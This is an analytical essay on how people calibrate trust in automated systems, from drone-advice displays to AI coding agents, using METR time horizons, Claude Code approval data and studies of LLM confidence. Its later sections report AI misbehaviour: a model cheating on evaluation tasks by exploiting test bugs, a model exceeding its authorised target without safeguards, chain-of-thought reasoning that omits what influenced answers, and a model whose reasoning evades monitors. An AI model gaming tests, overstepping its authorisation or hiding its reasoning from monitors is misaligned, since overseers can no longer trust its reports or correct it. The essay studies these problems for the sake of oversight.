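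Two of the awareness questions were also flawed. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had chosen to automate a task would remember this better than one whose software had done it unasked, so the question favored voluntary handoffs. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, but pilots don't receive such requests in flight.

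The case for voluntary handoffs is better. Radio scores averaged 69 when aviators decided on the handoffs and 44 when the software did, the clearest effect of handoffs on any task. While the fuel task was automated, aviators with voluntary handoffs spent 13% of their looking time on it, compared with 26% when the software decided. The researchers interpret this as trust, but it could also be complacency, since the automation was only slightly better than a novice. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference.

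The experiment could not show whether transparency improves decisions about advice, because the researchers did not score the aviators' responses to the software's suggestions as right or wrong. It also tested only one kind of transparency, a panel showing aviators the software's estimate of how busy they were. A display of how a drone has classified a radar contact would give a pilot very different information, which the pilot could compare with other sensors.

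### Why the results differ

A 2024 systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir, covering 17 experiments, found that transparency tended to improve operators' situation awareness and performance, without adding to their workload, when they responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. But the results varied with the task, the kind of machine and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display. A pilot handling four tasks may well get more use from a reason shown beside the suggestion than from a separate panel of graphs.

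A broader meta-analysis, published in 2024 by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is less encouraging. Across 106 experiments on people working with AI, explanations did not significantly change how well the person and the AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone. Many of the experiments tested decision aids for tasks such as classifying images or making diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about drones, but they are a reason not to assume that every explanation helps.

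Differences in what the displays showed explain much of the disagreement. A reason helps when it exposes a mistake that the operator can recognise. RoboLeader's reasons did this because the commander's messages contradicted the bad reasons. Showing the age of the information did not, because participants couldn't tell what it implied. The reasons added less when the map already showed the hazards on both routes.

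Timing and workload affect the result too. In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused after participants acknowledged a suggestion and resumed once they had decided, so they could think about RoboLeader's reasons without neglecting the camera feeds. The finding that reasons did not add to workload is therefore less reassuring for a pilot, who can't pause a battle to read them. The aviators' tasks continued while they looked at the extra panel, which is closer to a pilot's situation, though their task battery was otherwise a crude imitation of flying.

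Operators must also be able to act on what they learn. An aviator with forced handoffs could see on the transparent panel why the software was about to take over a task but could not refuse. The information might have helped the aviator prepare, but it could not have improved a decision the software had already made.

Whether a machine's reasons are worth reading depends heavily on how often it is wrong. In the first convoy experiment, a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, and reasons prevented about one wrong acceptance for every nine suggestions. If only 1% of the suggestions had been wrong and the reasons had been just as effective, participants would have had to read about 280 of them to prevent one wrong acceptance. At three seconds each, that is 14 minutes of reading, compared with about 25 seconds in the experiment. The extra reading may still be worthwhile if the error would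 kill someone, but operators may stop reading carefully long before they reach the message that matters, just as Manzey's students looked at readings without taking them in. We can't assume that a display will be as effective with a reliable machine as it was with one that erred a third of the time, and Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that it won't be.

Vogl and colleagues propose showing explanations only on demand or in quieter phases of a mission. This would take less of the pilot's attention and might suit a pilot who already doubts the drone, but it would do little for one who sees no reason to ask. The people who most needed RoboLeader's explanation were those who would otherwise have accepted the detour without thinking. A better compromise might be to show a short reason whenever the pilot has to accept or reject something, give details on request, and sound an alert when the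 software detects that it has failed.

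## Do these findings hold for AI agents that explain themselves in words?

A drone can show the reason for its advice only if someone has designed a display for it. An agent built on a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) can write a paragraph of reasons for anything it does. One example is Claude Code, made by Anthropic. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands to reach it.

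Most of the machines in the earlier experiments had a fixed job, such as diagnosing faults in a life-support system. A coding agent's job can range from renaming a file to rebuilding a payment system, so no single number can describe its reliability. It can also write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Developers also replace the model inside the agent every few months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026 in the update log of its chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

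### One agent, many reliabilities

METR times human experts on software tasks and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50%. (This measures how hard the task is. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.)

In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about three hours. A user who has heard only the first figure may give the model a two-day task that it has an even chance of failing.

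METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours, *b* is about 0.83, which gives these results:

| Time the task takes a human expert | Chance that the agent succeeds |
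|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

With the costs used earlier, checking was worthwhile for any machine less than 98.9% reliable, so the user should check the agent's work on all of these tasks. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person less than four minutes.

The curve is uncertain at both ends. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. So a user can't assume that an agent will do better on a 5-minute job than on a 25-minute one.

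Tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at a mixed task, then after succeeding at one task from this range, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at the same task again, but still only a 50% chance at a different one. A user who repeatedly watches an agent do the same job well therefore learns little about whether it can do a new one.

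People may overlook this because they are used to judging other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, whom you might also expect to be good at constructing sentences. The research it describes found that people form beliefs about language models in a similar way. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has low functional specificity, which is risky because a language model's skill at one task doesn't predict its skill at related tasks as well as a person's does.

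Tasks also differ in whether a computer can mark the work or only a person can judge it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An agent's record on computer-marked work is therefore weak evidence about work that only a person can judge. Benk and Sokol also think calibration is hardest to apply to that kind of work.

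Even a passed test can mislead users, because the agent may have cheated. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. A user who saw only the passing score would count the runs with cheating as successes and trust the agent more.

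Work inside companies is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections from METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam concludes that the projections greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, which could explain some of the gap. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so users should expect less from an agent at work than its score suggests.

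### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how this choice changed with experience among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

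Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user. The longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually coming to trust the agent.

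Anthropic acknowledges another explanation, that some users were changing a default setting they had never liked. The experienced group is also unusual, because anyone who completes 750 sessions within a few months must find the agent useful, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it long before.

The figures don't show whether these users had become complacent or better at supervising. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying less attention. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors that each kind of user missed.

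A later experiment comes closer to doing this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a coding exercise. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

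People approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use, but most commands are safe, so this rate is weak evidence of inattention. Approvals of the planted command are better evidence because approving it was certainly wrong.

The checking rule can be used to estimate when such prompts stop being useful. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous command does 10,000 units of harm, and reading a prompt takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. A user who catches 17% of dangerous commands prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.17 × 10,000 = 1.7 units of harm per prompt, which outweighs the effort of reading it. A user who catches 5% prevents only 0.5 units, which does not. An experienced user who turns the prompts off may therefore be giving up a check that was by then catching few dangerous commands.

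Users were much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. This may be because they are well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted. An experienced user who reads the plan, lets the agent run and interrupts when it goes wrong may be supervising it better than a beginner who clicks "approve" 100 times. But Anthropic doesn't report how many errors the interruptions caught, so this is only a plausible reading.

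Anthropic's solution is a second program, called auto mode, that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, the share stopped would have risen only to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to dismiss, and it resembles what Parasuraman and colleagues saw in people watching engine gauges.

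Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This recreates the out-of-the-loop problem, because the user has to start judging individual commands just when the agent is having trouble, possibly after hours without reviewing any. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

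### Does a confident answer deserve confidence?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, so that their estimates could be compared directly with the model's accuracy. Across the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. They saw the question and the model's response, but not the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which the researchers call model confidence.

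People's estimates of the models' accuracy were further off than the models' own confidence, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So the model had information about which answers were doubtful, but its explanations did not convey it.

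Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive display in the previous section's example has the same effect, but added length can produce it even when nobody intends to persuade.

Honest wording helped. People's confidence fell when an answer began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings for answers whose wording had matched model confidence, and both gaps narrowed. (They selected these ratings afterwards, so this was a simulation of better wording and not a separate trial.)

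Matching the wording to model confidence improved participants' estimates, but not their accuracy when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one, ask an expert or postpone the decision.

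Wording can change decisions in other circumstances. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

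These experiments used single questions, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake makes the job fail, the job has only a 61% chance of success, even though the agent would be justified in being confident about each step. It would be more useful for the agent to tell the user how confident it is in the finished job, and which steps were the most doubtful, than to report its confidence in each step.

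### Is the written reason the real one?

Designers can make a drone's display read the same data as the software that steers it. But a language model produces its explanation the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what determined the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the output.

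Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint, for example, appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

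Hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The most faithful model acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of its cases, and the least faithful in 39.7%. The average for hints that appealed to agreement with the user was 53.9%. A 2025 experiment, which Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Similarly, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the acknowledgment appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases.

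All these percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account can still be true, and no explanation could list every influence on an answer. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but an omission can still mislead. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier partly because the user's manager praised it in an email, but its explanation mentions only price and delivery times. What it says about both may be true, but the user will take the recommendation as independent support for the manager's opinion.

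Whether an agent's stated reason needs to reflect what produced its advice depends on how the user will use it. In the convoy experiment, participants caught RoboLeader's mistakes by checking its reasons against the commander's messages. This check would have worked even if something else had produced the advice, because a detour around fog is unnecessary once the fog has lifted. But a user who wants to predict what an agent will do next needs a reason that reflects what actually drives its behavior.

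### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

Developers use an agent's written reasoning to catch it doing things it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading that reasoning can detect such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to. The technical document released with the model called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

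Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, which would make it harder for people to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information, which first reported on the design, for causing undue alarm.

OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to act as intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning is harder to read.

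A model can misbehave less often and still be harder to supervise. Suppose an old model does something harmful in 10 out of 10,000 tasks, and monitoring catches 90% of these cases and misses one. A new model does so in only five, but monitoring catches 60% and misses two. These numbers are invented, and monitoring could miss more or fewer cases with Astra than with an older model. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. Users would also be wise to check the files an agent has changed as well as its account of the changes.

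### Practice on a model that will soon be gone

A user's old way of checking a model can be unnecessary or unsafe with a new one. In a test reported by OpenAI, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. A user who had learned to watch Sol for this might waste time doing the same with Astra. Someone used to spotting trouble by reading Sol's reasoning might also keep relying on that check with Astra, even though it had become weaker. The doctor in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* faced a similar problem after an update.

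Users may also not have enough time to learn what a model can do before the developer replaces it. If someone gives an agent one task of a particular kind every working day, and the developer replaces the model after three months, the agent will have done about 60 of those tasks. Even if it succeeds at all of them, the 3/*n* rule excludes only failure rates above about 5%, and the record describes a model the user no longer has. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, but they may divide those hours among many kinds of task.

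No study appears to have tested whether practice on one model prepares people for the next. The autopilot training at Delft suggests it might, because pilots who understood how settings depended on sensors could diagnose failures they had never seen. Some knowledge about agents may carry over in the same way, such as knowing that code can pass its tests without doing the job, but knowing that a particular model makes mistakes with dates probably won't.

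There also seems to be no experiment on whether simulated failures train the users of software agents. Anthropic planted a dangerous command and measured how many people noticed it, but not whether noticing or missing it made them more careful. The test would be easy to extend. Researchers could immediately tell half of the testers who approved the command what they had done, and give the other half only a general warning. They could then plant a second dangerous command, followed by a different kind of failure, such as a false statement that the agent had tested its code. If the results followed those of Bahner and colleagues, the first group would catch the second command more often but believe the false statement as often as everyone else. Repeating the test a month later with a new model would show whether the first group was still more careful.
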